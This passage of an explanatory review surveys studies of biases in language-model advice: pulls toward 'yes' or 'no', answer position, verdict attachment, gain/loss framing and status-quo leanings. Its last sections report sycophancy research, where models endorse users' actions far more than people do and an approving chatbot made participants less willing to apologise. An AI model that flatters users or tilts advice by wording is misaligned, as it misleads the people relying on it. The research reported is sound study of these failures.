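Huang found that yes–no bias persists in newer models but varies in strength. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 toward "no", where −1 is the strongest possible. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same company, had a slight pull toward "yes". Neither release date nor size predicted the results. Post-training may cause the bias, but it evidently doesn't have to, and a developer can change the bias from one model to the next, perhaps unintentionally.

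Omission bias now varies more between models too. In OMIT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly leaned toward refraining, but GPT-4o, one of the four models in Cheung and colleagues' study, did not. This does not prove that GPT-4o improved, because the two studies used different scenarios and companies update models without changing their names.

A preference for leaving things alone also appears outside moral dilemmas. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a study that sent nearly 55,000 prompts to 11 models, on subjects such as cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy. When the question was whether to proceed with a plan, the answer was "yes" 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% of the time if it was new. A preference for the word "no" can't explain this difference, because it would lower both figures. Some of the difference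 may be reasonable, because the fact that a plan is already in place, as with the hospital's booking, is evidence for keeping it. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) adds that the advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias.

The Waterloo researchers also found that, in almost every place tested, the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This gap can arise without bias. If 20% of buyers in a country choose an electric car, an adviser with no other information about its users might recommend a petrol car to all of them, because that is more likely to suit each one.

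In Norway, though, where most new cars are electric, the same reasoning would lead the adviser to recommend electric cars more often than people buy them, but the models still recommended them less often. This may be because much of the pretraining text describes earlier years, when fewer people drove electric cars. A model could then favour the old choice without having been trained to be cautious.

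## Separating the answer word, its position and the verdict

When a model answers "no" to "Do you approve of killing the deer?", it rejects the proposal and uses the word "no". If the prompt ended with "answer yes or no", it also picks the last option. Only the rejection is a judgment about the deer. The model might have given the same answer because it favours the word "no" or the last option listed.

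Either habit can look like a preference for inaction, because people usually ask whether to do something, and "no" then means not doing it. The table shows the answers a model would give if a single tendency determined all of them.

| Tendency | "Should I leave my job?" | "Should I stay in my job?" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours refraining | No | Yes |
| Favours acting | Yes | No |
| Favours the answer "no" | No | No |
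| Affirms whatever the question proposes | Yes | Yes |

Asking the opposite question, as in the example of the roommate and the call, separates a preference for refraining from a preference for "no". But if the model answers "no" to both questions, the cause could still be the word itself, its place in the prompt or a tendency to reject any proposal.

### When a label looks like a moral view

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found this kind of confusion in an earlier experiment by Takemoto. Models had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2" for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car carried on in one case and swerved in the other, killing different people. The program that generated the scenarios gave swerving the same label in all 24,805 scenarios that compared it with carrying on. A model that always picked the same label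 would therefore have appeared to strongly favour either swerving or carrying on.

When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. When they then tested eight models with balanced labels, it was hard to conclude that the models preferred either action or inaction.

Labels mattered much less when one option was plainly better. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in 19.8% of the dilemmas when letters replaced the case numbers. When one option killed people and the other killed nobody, it chose correctly 99.7% of the time with case numbers and 97.7% with letters.

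Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason reliably about moral dilemmas. Their results for the smallest models support this, but unstable answers alone do not prove it, because the form of the question can distort a model's answers even when its underlying view is stable. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Approve or oppose, yes first or no first

Huang designed his yes-or-no questions to separate a model's view from these distortions. He collected 1.35 million answers on 20 moral dilemmas from the ten models whose graded ratings appear earlier. Two of his questions differ only in whether they ask "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action, so a consistent model gives them opposite answers.

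For each dilemma he picks one of the two courses and estimates how often the model chooses it:

- *p*₊ is the chance that the model chooses the course when choosing it means saying "yes";
- *p*₋ is the chance that the model chooses the same course when choosing it means saying "no".

Two figures then separate the model's stance from the bias:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether it approves of killing the deer, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes killing the deer. Then *p*₊ is 0.3 and *p*₋ is 0.9, so *z* is +0.2 and *b* is −0.6. The model mildly favours killing the deer and is strongly biased toward answering "no". A researcher who asked only the first question would see it recommend acting 30% of the time and call it reluctant to act, but averaged across both questions, it recommends acting 60% of the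 time.

The bias *b* still combines the word with its position. To separate them, Huang also reversed the order of the permitted answers, so that some prompts offered "yes or no" and others "no or yes". A pull toward the word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull toward a position switches from one word to the other:

*b* with "yes" first = word pull + position pull

*b* with "no" first = word pull − position pull

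The word pull is therefore the average of the two biases, and the position pull is half the difference between them. A negative word pull favours "no", and a negative position pull favours the last option. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, the bias with "yes" first was −0.91, the sum of a word pull of −0.70 and a position pull of −0.21. Putting "no" first would shrink the bias by almost half, to roughly −0.5.

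### Letters in place of "yes" and "no"

The word pull has a further ambiguity, because a model that favours "yes" may be favouring the word itself or affirming what the question proposes. Huang separated these with neutral labels, using "A" for yes and "B" for no, or the reverse. Combining the two label assignments with the two orders and the two verbs gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms of each question.

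Affirming supports a course of action in half of these forms and opposes it in the other half. A consistent model therefore affirms exactly half the time, whatever its view. Verdict attachment is the share of answers that affirm minus the share that reject. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had a verdict attachment of +0.42, affirming about 71% of the time and rejecting about 29%.

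The preference for affirming does not depend on the letters used as labels. Huang repeated the test on this model with other labels, including numerals, plus and minus signs, and the Chinese words for yes and no. The model favoured affirming in all 15 combinations of labels and reasoning level, by between 0.16 and 0.42.

### Two different biases

The table compares the two models with two others. All four had reasoning switched off.

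| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word pull | Position pull | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two older Claude models show no clear tendency to reject proposals when they answer with letters instead of "yes" or "no". Their bias comes from the word "no" and from its coming last. GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased when a researcher only flips the question, but it favours one verdict more strongly than any other model tested.

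These averages cover only 18 dilemmas, because safety filters blocked some models from answering the other two. The dilemmas are also well known, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. Having more than a million answers makes each average precise but doesn't make the dilemmas more representative. The evidence on Sonnet 4.5 is weaker, since many of its answers were unusable and its verdict attachment was calculated from only 11 dilemmas. Even so, after a correction for the number of comparisons, 20 of the 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias from the form of the question.

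Sonnet 4.5's result supports one possible explanation for its no/no pairs in OMIT, a bias toward the word "no". But the model also favoured the same outcome in 82% of OMIT's pairs, so the bias must be weaker there than in Huang's questions. Repeating OMIT with neutral labels would show how much of the model's lean remains without that word.

GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment is harder to interpret. In a plain yes-or-no question, affirming means saying "yes", so an attachment of +0.42 should have produced a clear pull toward "yes", but the word pull was close to zero. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled the attachment, or the attachment may appear only when the model has to answer in a code. The code explanation seems more likely, because the model favoured the label "I do" over "I do not", and a bias against affirmative words would have produced the opposite.

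Huang also tested whether his results depend on the words "approve" and "oppose". For three models, he replaced the one-word change with two fully reworded questions, each proposing one of the two courses. For example, one could ask "Do you leave the call to help?" or "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a bias of −0.29 toward "no" appeared in the plain yes-or-no version. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 now answered "no" to almost every question, with biases of −0.96 and −0.94.

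The reworded questions are a better guide to advice, because people more often ask whether to do something than whether someone opposes it. They suggest that the tendency to answer "no" is the more practical concern, and that the +0.42 is specific to one way of asking.

### Affirming a proposal and favouring action

If one user asks whether to leave her job and another asks whether to stay, a model with verdict attachment advises the first to leave and the second to stay. Its advice favours neither acting nor refraining. Huang also distinguishes this from flattery, because his prompts express no opinion for the model to agree with.

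Every question in OMIT proposes an action, so a model that says yes to whatever it reads gives yes/yes pairs and appears to have an action bias. If half of the questions proposed refraining instead, such as "Will the driver let the friend go ahead?", always saying yes would favour acting in one half and refraining in the other, and the effect would cancel out in the average.

A complete test therefore needs all four kinds of question from the roommate example. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters, and randomly swapping which letter stands for which answer, would also remove the effect of the words themselves.

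### Why close calls show the most bias

A pull toward "no" rarely changes the answer of a model with a firm view. To describe this, Huang adds a shift, *m*, to the curve that relates a model's stance to its choices:

*p*₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(stance + *m*) / *s*))

*p*₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(stance − *m*) / *s*))

Here *s* again measures how gradually the model switches from one course to the other. Suppose *m* is −0.2, a pull toward "no", and *s* is 0.2. If the model is undecided, with a stance of 0, *p*₊ is 0.27 and *p*₋ is 0.73, which gives a bias of −0.46. If its stance is 0.8, *p*₊ is 0.95 and *p*₋ is 0.99, which gives a bias of −0.04. The same pull produces a bias more than ten times as large when the model is undecided.

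A test made of easy questions will make almost any model look consistent. Among the models with almost no bias in plain yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off provides the best evidence that its pull is small, because 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash had only three close calls, and the curve suggests that two opposite pulls cancel out in its small average. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had low bias, but it switched so abruptly between courses that the size of any pull is uncertain.

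Huang tested the curve by predicting Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before he looked at its yes-or-no answers. He predicted a word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37, and the results were −0.49 and −0.32. But his predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position pull better. The curve is a reasonable account of why averages differ between sets of questions, but it is little help in predicting how much a particular user's answer will shift.

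### What reasoning repairs

Letting a model reason before it answers reduced the largest biases. In plain questions with "yes" first, Sonnet 4.5's bias fell from −0.91 to −0.22, Haiku 4.5's from −0.74 to −0.42, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04.

More reasoning reduced only some parts of the bias. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning shrank the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word pull at about −0.16. In GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22 as reasoning increased, while the bias in plain questions stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A researcher who only flipped the question would have reported that reasoning had no effect. In GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning effort raised the bias from +0.01 to +0.19, and high effort lowered it only to +0.11.

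Models also do not always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning for 96.5% of questions, and Sonnet 5 produced none for 99.1%. With an allowance of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Studies that compare reasoning on with reasoning off may therefore be comparing two nearly identical conditions.

Huang collected the maximum-reasoning answers for Sonnet 4.6 about two weeks after the others, which complicates the comparison. He separately found that one measure of this model's sensitivity to answer order had roughly halved in seven weeks, with reasoning off and the model name unchanged. A related measure of its bias between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273.

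Lee and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved the omission rate in OMIT. Given these results, some of that fall may reflect a weaker bias toward the word "no" rather than less reluctance to act. The weaker bias may also help explain why some no/no pairs became yes/yes pairs.

### Everyday decisions and newer models

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as which job offer to take or whether to move to a new city. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no". Each test asked about both options in separate conversations, so a model that always endorsed exactly one of them would say "yes" 50% of the time.

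The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for three ways of asking about an option, X. In the middle column, the prompt names both options before asking about X.

| Model | "Is X the better choice?" | The same, with both options named | "Should I go with X?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84 | 79 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59 | 38 | 71 |
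| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48 | 28 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 39 | 84 |
| Average of all models | 48 | 31 | 71 |

Sonnet 4.5 again answers "no" to nearly every question and Sonnet 5 answers "yes" to nearly every one. Huang's results on quite different questions point in the same direction. One of the decisions is whether to move to a new city or stay put. A model that answers "no" both when asked about moving and when asked about staying has not recommended staying, but a user who asked only about moving would think it had.

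Not all of this is bias, because two jobs can both be good enough to take, and it is then reasonable to answer "yes" to "Should I go with X?" for each. A "no" to both can also be a refusal to choose between two matters of taste. A coder read 47 longer replies that began with "no" and found that 24 were refusals or a form of "it depends".

Parikh mainly studied what happens when the user adds "right?" to a statement, as in "The startup is the better choice, right?" Compared with the neutral question "Is the startup the better choice?", adding "right?" made older models slightly more likely to agree and newer ones less likely. The change in agreement went from +4 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. It went from zero or positive to negative in all six model families except DeepSeek.

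Part of the older models' agreement was a tendency to say the word "yes". When models answered with letters instead of words, the effect of "right?" fell from +16 to 0 points in Qwen 2.5 72B and from +24 to +6 in Phi-4. "Right?" clearly reduced agreement in 49 models, and it still did so in 48 of them when they answered with letters, so the newer models' resistance was not just a tendency to say "no".

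But the trend across generations depends on which neutral question is the baseline. Compared with "Should I go with the startup?", adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points on average, in old and new models alike. When the neutral question named both options, the trend was weak and came mostly from the GPT models. Comparing "maybe?" directly with "right?" requires no neutral question and gave steadier results. Models agreed more with "maybe?" in nearly every case, by 21 to 30 points depending on the wording.

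Parikh's results don't contradict Huang's finding that release date did not predict bias, because a model's response to an added "right?" differs from its bias toward a word or a verdict. Neither study supports applying a fixed correction to models of a certain age.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

The simplest way to avoid a bias in answer words is not to prescribe any. Huang described each dilemma and its two courses, then asked the model to state in its own words what it would do, without "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model judged which course the first had chosen, if either.

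Models rarely used this freedom to avoid the question. Two judges from different companies both found a clear choice in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. The 159 disagreements were all about whether an answer had made a clear choice, never about which choice it had made. Changing the order of the judges' options, or replacing the options' labels with neutral ones, reversed none of the recorded choices.

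These checks matter because judges can have the same bias. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a judge that answers "yes" both to a statement about a text and to its negation. Huang's judges had an easier task because they only had to record the decision stated in each answer.

He also read 120 deliberately difficult answers himself, without seeing the judges' verdicts. He agreed almost perfectly with both judges on which course an answer chose, but only 88% and 78% of the time on whether it chose one at all. This distinction matters for advice because "wait until you know more" can look like a failure to commit when it is a recommendation.

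The choices recorded from free text matched the stance *z* from the yes-or-no questions as closely as they matched the graded ratings. This suggests that balanced yes-or-no questions can recover a model's view, even when any one of them alone would be misleading.

Any real reluctance to act would still show up in open-ended answers. To measure it, researchers could present both versions of a mirrored pair, ask what the decision-maker should do, and have a judge record the outcome the answer favours. If the model still recommended leaving the deer alone in the first version and letting the friend kill it in the second, a preference for the word "no" could not be the reason.

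## Stating the odds as success or as failure

A user is thinking of putting $8,000 of her $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. She can tell a chatbot that she has a 60% chance of a good financial outcome or a 40% chance of not getting one. The odds are the same, but the first wording gives the chance of success (a gain frame) and the second gives the chance of failure (a loss frame). In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put questions like this to seven models and found that the frame often changed the advice.

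In the break-even rule, both sentences give the same *p* of 0.6, so the wording should make no difference. But a model may value acting less when failure is mentioned, as if it were subtracting a penalty like *k*. If the possible gain and loss are both 1, investing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A model that subtracts more than 0.2 only when the odds are stated as failure will advise against investing in that case, but recommend it when the same odds are stated as success.

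In this test, a consistent model gives the same answer whether the user states the odds as success or as failure, because in both cases the money stays in her account if she does nothing. In a mirrored pair the default changes, so a consistent model has to change its answer.

| Answers to the two versions | Default reversed | Odds restated |
|---|---|---|
| No and no | Omission bias | Consistent advice against the step |
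| Yes and yes | Action bias | Consistent advice for the step |
| One yes, one no | Frame-consistent answer | Effect of the gain or loss frame |

A model that advised against every step would therefore look perfectly consistent when researchers restated the odds.

### How the frame changes the advice

The benchmark, FrameBench-HPS, covers 240 decisions, 60 each in health, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the researchers selected and edited the final set. The decisions include whether to start a treatment a doctor has recommended, quit a part-time job to study for an exam, or sign a settlement in a workplace dispute. Every prompt ends with "What should I do?"

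Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. Each of these versions has a gain frame, a loss frame and a neutral wording ("estimated probability of a positive outcome"), for a total of 2,880 prompts. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each prompt in a separate conversation, and rated the risk of the step and their confidence in the recommendation from 1 to 5.

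The recommendation differed between the gain and loss frames in 2,153 of 6,644 complete sets of answers (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 sets (0.63%). The most common change, in 1,301 sets, was from "uncertain" in the gain frame to "no" in the loss frame. In another 681, "yes" became "uncertain". These two changes, which make up 92% of the total, both made the advice less favourable to the step. In 129 sets, the loss frame made the advice more favourable, changing "no" to "uncertain" or "uncertain" to "yes".

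The loss frame made the models more negative but not more hesitant, since more answers moved out of "uncertain" than into it. Their stated confidence rose by 0.35 points on average, and their risk ratings by 0.29.

A change from "uncertain" to "no" can matter to a user almost as much as a full reversal. A user who gets "uncertain" still has a decision to make and may find out more first, but one who gets "no" has been advised to drop the idea. "Uncertain" may also be the better answer, because most of the scenarios don't specify how much the user stands to gain or lose.

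Three people compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which frame had produced each answer. They judged that the loss-frame answers presented the step as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and guided the user more directly (3.55 against 3.23). They found no clear difference in how certain the answers sounded, so a user might not notice the rise in stated confidence. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so these scores are rough.

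### Differences between models and odds

| Model | Recommendation changed (%) | Yes–no reversals (%) | Rise in risk rating in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3 | 1.98 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4 | 1.47 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

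GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall average, but the effect is still large without it. The other six models changed their recommendation in about 27% of sets on average.

The frame had the strongest effect on the ratings when success was unlikely.

| Chance of success | Change in risk rating in the loss frame | Change in stated confidence in the loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
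| 40% | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| 60% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% | +0.11 | −0.14 |

The models may be responding to the size of the number in the prompt. When the chance of success is 20%, the loss frame gives an 80% chance of failure, which seems to support a firm "no". When the chance of success is 80%, the gain frame has the larger number, and the models were slightly more confident with that frame. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

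Random variation can't account for most of the changes. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and gave each prompt to three of the models three times. Recommendations differed in 7.1% of comparisons between repeats of the same prompt and in 34.3% of comparisons between gain and loss frames.

The ranking of the models was less stable than the average. With the conversational prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32.0% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%, the reverse of their order in the main test. The smaller set of scenarios may explain part of this reversal, but it is still a reason not to choose a model based on a difference of a few points in the table.

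### Giving both odds

The researchers also tried a simple fix, replacing the user's sentence with one that gives both odds. In the startup example, both frames become the same sentence, which gives a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of not getting one. Across the three models, the recommendation changed in 6.7% of cases instead of 34.2%, and the average difference in risk ratings almost disappeared.

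The remaining 6.7% is about what random variation alone would produce. This is expected because the repair gives the model the same statement of the odds whichever frame the user chose. It doesn't make the model better at recognising equivalent odds. When the researchers instead left the user's sentence unchanged and told the model to work out both probabilities, the recommendation still changed in 22.8% of comparisons.

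A model that gives the same advice however the odds are stated can still be wrong. With a 60% chance of success, investing is worthwhile only if the possible loss is less than one and a half times the possible gain. The model can't determine whether that is true for a particular user by restating the odds. Restating them may even hide useful information, since someone who mentions only the chance of failure may be especially worried about losing the money. The model could ask how much the user can afford to lose instead of guessing from the wording.

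The repair also works only when there is a number to restate, so it can't help someone who writes that a plan "might not work". Wording can also influence choices when the prompt contains no odds. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, described one voting game in two ways to 82 models. The models chose the option that risked their own lives in 4.3% of trials with one description and 68.8% with the other.

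### Sure things and gambles

Research on framing in people has mostly used a different kind of problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease threatens 600 people. In the gain frame, one programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The loss frame describes the same outcomes as deaths, so 400 people die for certain under the first programme. People tend to choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

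In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave problems of this kind to six models that answered without reasoning first. All six chose the sure option less often in the loss frame than in the gain frame, with differences ranging from 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-4.1 chose it every time in the gain frame and 38% of the time in the loss frame.

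The loss frame therefore made these models take more risks, whereas in FrameBench-HPS it made models more cautious. The two results are compatible because the loss frame in the disease problem presents the sure option as a certain loss that only the gamble can avoid. In the startup question, the loss frame draws attention to the chance that the risky step will fail, and the prompt omits the result of keeping the money. The disease problem also offers two programmes and no option of doing nothing, so it can't test whether models prefer acting or refraining.

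More information reduced the effect of wording in most of the models, but not reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand let the models read up to four cards about matters such as cost and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with a limit of four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with a limit of two, then rose to 66 with a limit of four. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to a stronger case for the sure option rather than less sensitivity to wording.

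Framing can also change a model's probabilities while barely changing its choices. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave a classic problem of this type to Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev chose the sure option in 100% of gain-frame trials and 97% of loss-frame trials, compared with 72% and 22% for people in the original study. But Jev's probability for the gamble was about 34 points higher in the loss frame than in the gain frame. In an adapted version of the problem, it was about 11 points lower in the loss frame, and Jev chose the sure option every time. Software that used only Jev's choices would show little of this effect, but software that acted when a probability passed a threshold could behave quite differently in the two frames.

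### Why reasoning helps in some tests

Some studies suggest that framing effects have largely disappeared in models trained to reason before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between lotteries. The frame had little effect on the reasoning models but strongly affected the ordinary conversational models, more than it affected people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference.

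However, the loss frame in that study turned winnings into losses rather than restating the same odds. One pair offered a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so it is the better choice by that standard. In the loss version, the gamble costs 4,000 on average and the sure option costs 3,500, so the sure option is better. A model that calculates averages switches options, and Ge and colleagues count this as consistent. Their result shows that reasoning models do the arithmetic when a prompt contains all the numbers.

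The startup question gives a probability but no size for the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found largely insensitive to the frame, yet it changed its recommendation in 32.6% of the FrameBench-HPS sets.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) provides further evidence that reasoning is not a general cure for bias. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, two more of the reasoning models from the lottery study, answered questions about business decisions on a numbered scale. In all seven, the frame moved answers in the opposite direction from the one expected in people, by about a third of the scale on average. Across six kinds of bias, reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. However, the framing result comes from only five scenarios, and GPT-5.1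 averaged fewer than 120 tokens of reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about long deliberation.

*The Bias is in the Details* (2025), an earlier study of 45 models, found DeepSeek-R1 more resistant to framing than other models. Kraishan points out that this need not conflict with his result, because a test designed to detect only the human pattern will count a model as resistant even if its answers shift just as far in the opposite direction.

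The story around the numbers can also change the effect of framing. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, two of them reasoning models, choices between options with equal average payoffs. In a story about a championship game, the models took the biggest gamble 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% of the time when the score was level. In a story about a career change, the loss frame had the opposite effect, with the models choosing the safest option 87% of the time, compared with 42% in the gain frame. When Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the framing effect disappeared.

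Payne's loss frames also changed the situation. A team that is behind near the end of a game has a good reason to gamble, so some of the difference is sensible. But his career story is more like a request for advice than the lotteries are, and in that story the loss frame led to greater caution, as in FrameBench-HPS.

A model's advice may also depend on whether it compares two options or judges one. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), nine models choosing between gambles and sure amounts gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of equal gains, while people give them about twice the weight. Yet the models' ratings of single outcomes did show a difference between gains and losses. Someone who asks only whether to invest in a startup is asking the model to judge one option, so good performance on gambles may not carry over.

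Researchers could test this by adding the sizes of the gain and loss to the FrameBench-HPS scenarios and running the same models with and without reasoning. If reasoning removed the effect only when the prompt included those amounts, the models would be relying on arithmetic they can't do for most requests for advice.

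## Advice about what the user already wants to do

People who ask for advice usually reveal what they are planning. A model that endorses every plan favours neither acting nor refraining. But if 70 of 100 users plan to change something and the rest plan to leave things alone, the model will recommend acting 70% of the time. A researcher who only counted recommendations would think it had an action bias.

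Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users too much or flatters them. Unlike verdict attachment, sycophancy depends on what the user believes or wants.

### How often models endorse users' actions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. (They are a different team from Cheung and colleagues.) Their main measure is the action endorsement rate:

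explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit objections)

| Prompts | Number | What the user describes | People's rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | Past actions and plans | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | Past conduct | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 6,560 | Past actions and plans | – | 47% |

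The paper's main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The counts in an earlier version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that this is a difference in percentage points. On requests for advice, the models' rate was more than twice that of people. The figure in the second row is 0% because the researchers kept only posts where the forum blamed the writer.

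Only some of these prompts concern a choice the user still has to make. In the Reddit posts, people ask for a verdict on something they have already done, such as leaving rubbish in a park that had no bins, so a model that excuses the writer has not recommended acting or refraining. The harmful statements include both past and planned actions. For example, one writer has already revealed a secret, while another is considering lying about when some documents were sent. Cheng and colleagues combine past and planned actions in a single rate, so we can't tell from it how often models endorse plans.

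Some plans are plans to do nothing. In one statement, the writer says they won't do anything because they don't have to. GPT-5 called this "a powerful realization" and suggested ways to make doing nothing intentional. The measure counts such a reply as endorsing an action, although it supports refraining.

The earlier version's counts for the requests for advice also help to explain the gap. The firmest conclusion is that models seldom tell users they are wrong. Each model explicitly objected to the user's action in only 2% to 7% of all its replies, while people did so in 19% of theirs. Models varied more in how often they explicitly endorsed the action. GPT-5 did so in 39% of all its replies, compared with 12% for people, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, were no more likely than people to endorse it.

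The rate leaves out replies that contained neither an explicit endorsement nor an explicit objection, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to requests for advice. Some of these replies helped with the user's plan without commenting on it, and the human checkers could not reliably tell them from neutral ones. Practical help is a form of support for someone deciding whether to go ahead, so the excluded replies could matter a great deal. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also found errors by the language model that sorted the replies, and added instructions to correct them.

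The human comparison is also questionable, because the people were mostly popular Reddit commenters, with a few professional columnists, and a friend might be gentler. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a critical letter in *Science*, Cheng's team accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

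### What agreement does to the user's choice

Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 participants talked with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

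After the live conversations, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.55 to 2.07 points for being in the right and 1.04 to 1.34 points for making amends.

The conflicts were in the past, but people could still choose whether to apologise. Not apologising meant doing nothing, so the model's approval of their past behaviour made them more inclined towards inaction. The model didn't need to advise against apologising to have this effect, and its instructions told it not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one.

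These experiments compare approving replies with disapproving ones. They include no neutral replies and no group that decided alone, so they can't show whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people more attached to their plans than they would be without it.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants then decided without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

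The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already leaned towards. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than those who had no chat. The extra-sycophantic chatbot brought them together less, but it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people apart.

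The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contains useful information and users allow for some of the slant. The participants were making new choices, mostly in standard economic tasks, whereas the people in the *Science* study were defending something they had done. Someone leaning toward an investment may be easier to persuade than someone who is sure a quarrel was not their fault. How often a model agrees with its users is therefore a poor guide to what they will do.

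### When the forum says leave and the model suggests a talk

Models look much more hesitant in *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026). Van Nuenen gave four models 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum and compared each reply with the highest-voted substantial comment. In one post, a partner tracks the writer's location and restricts her friendships. The commenter calls this abuse and tells her to leave, while a model asks whether she has tried an open conversation about how his behaviour makes her feel.

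The main measure is a leave ratio, which counts words:

leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

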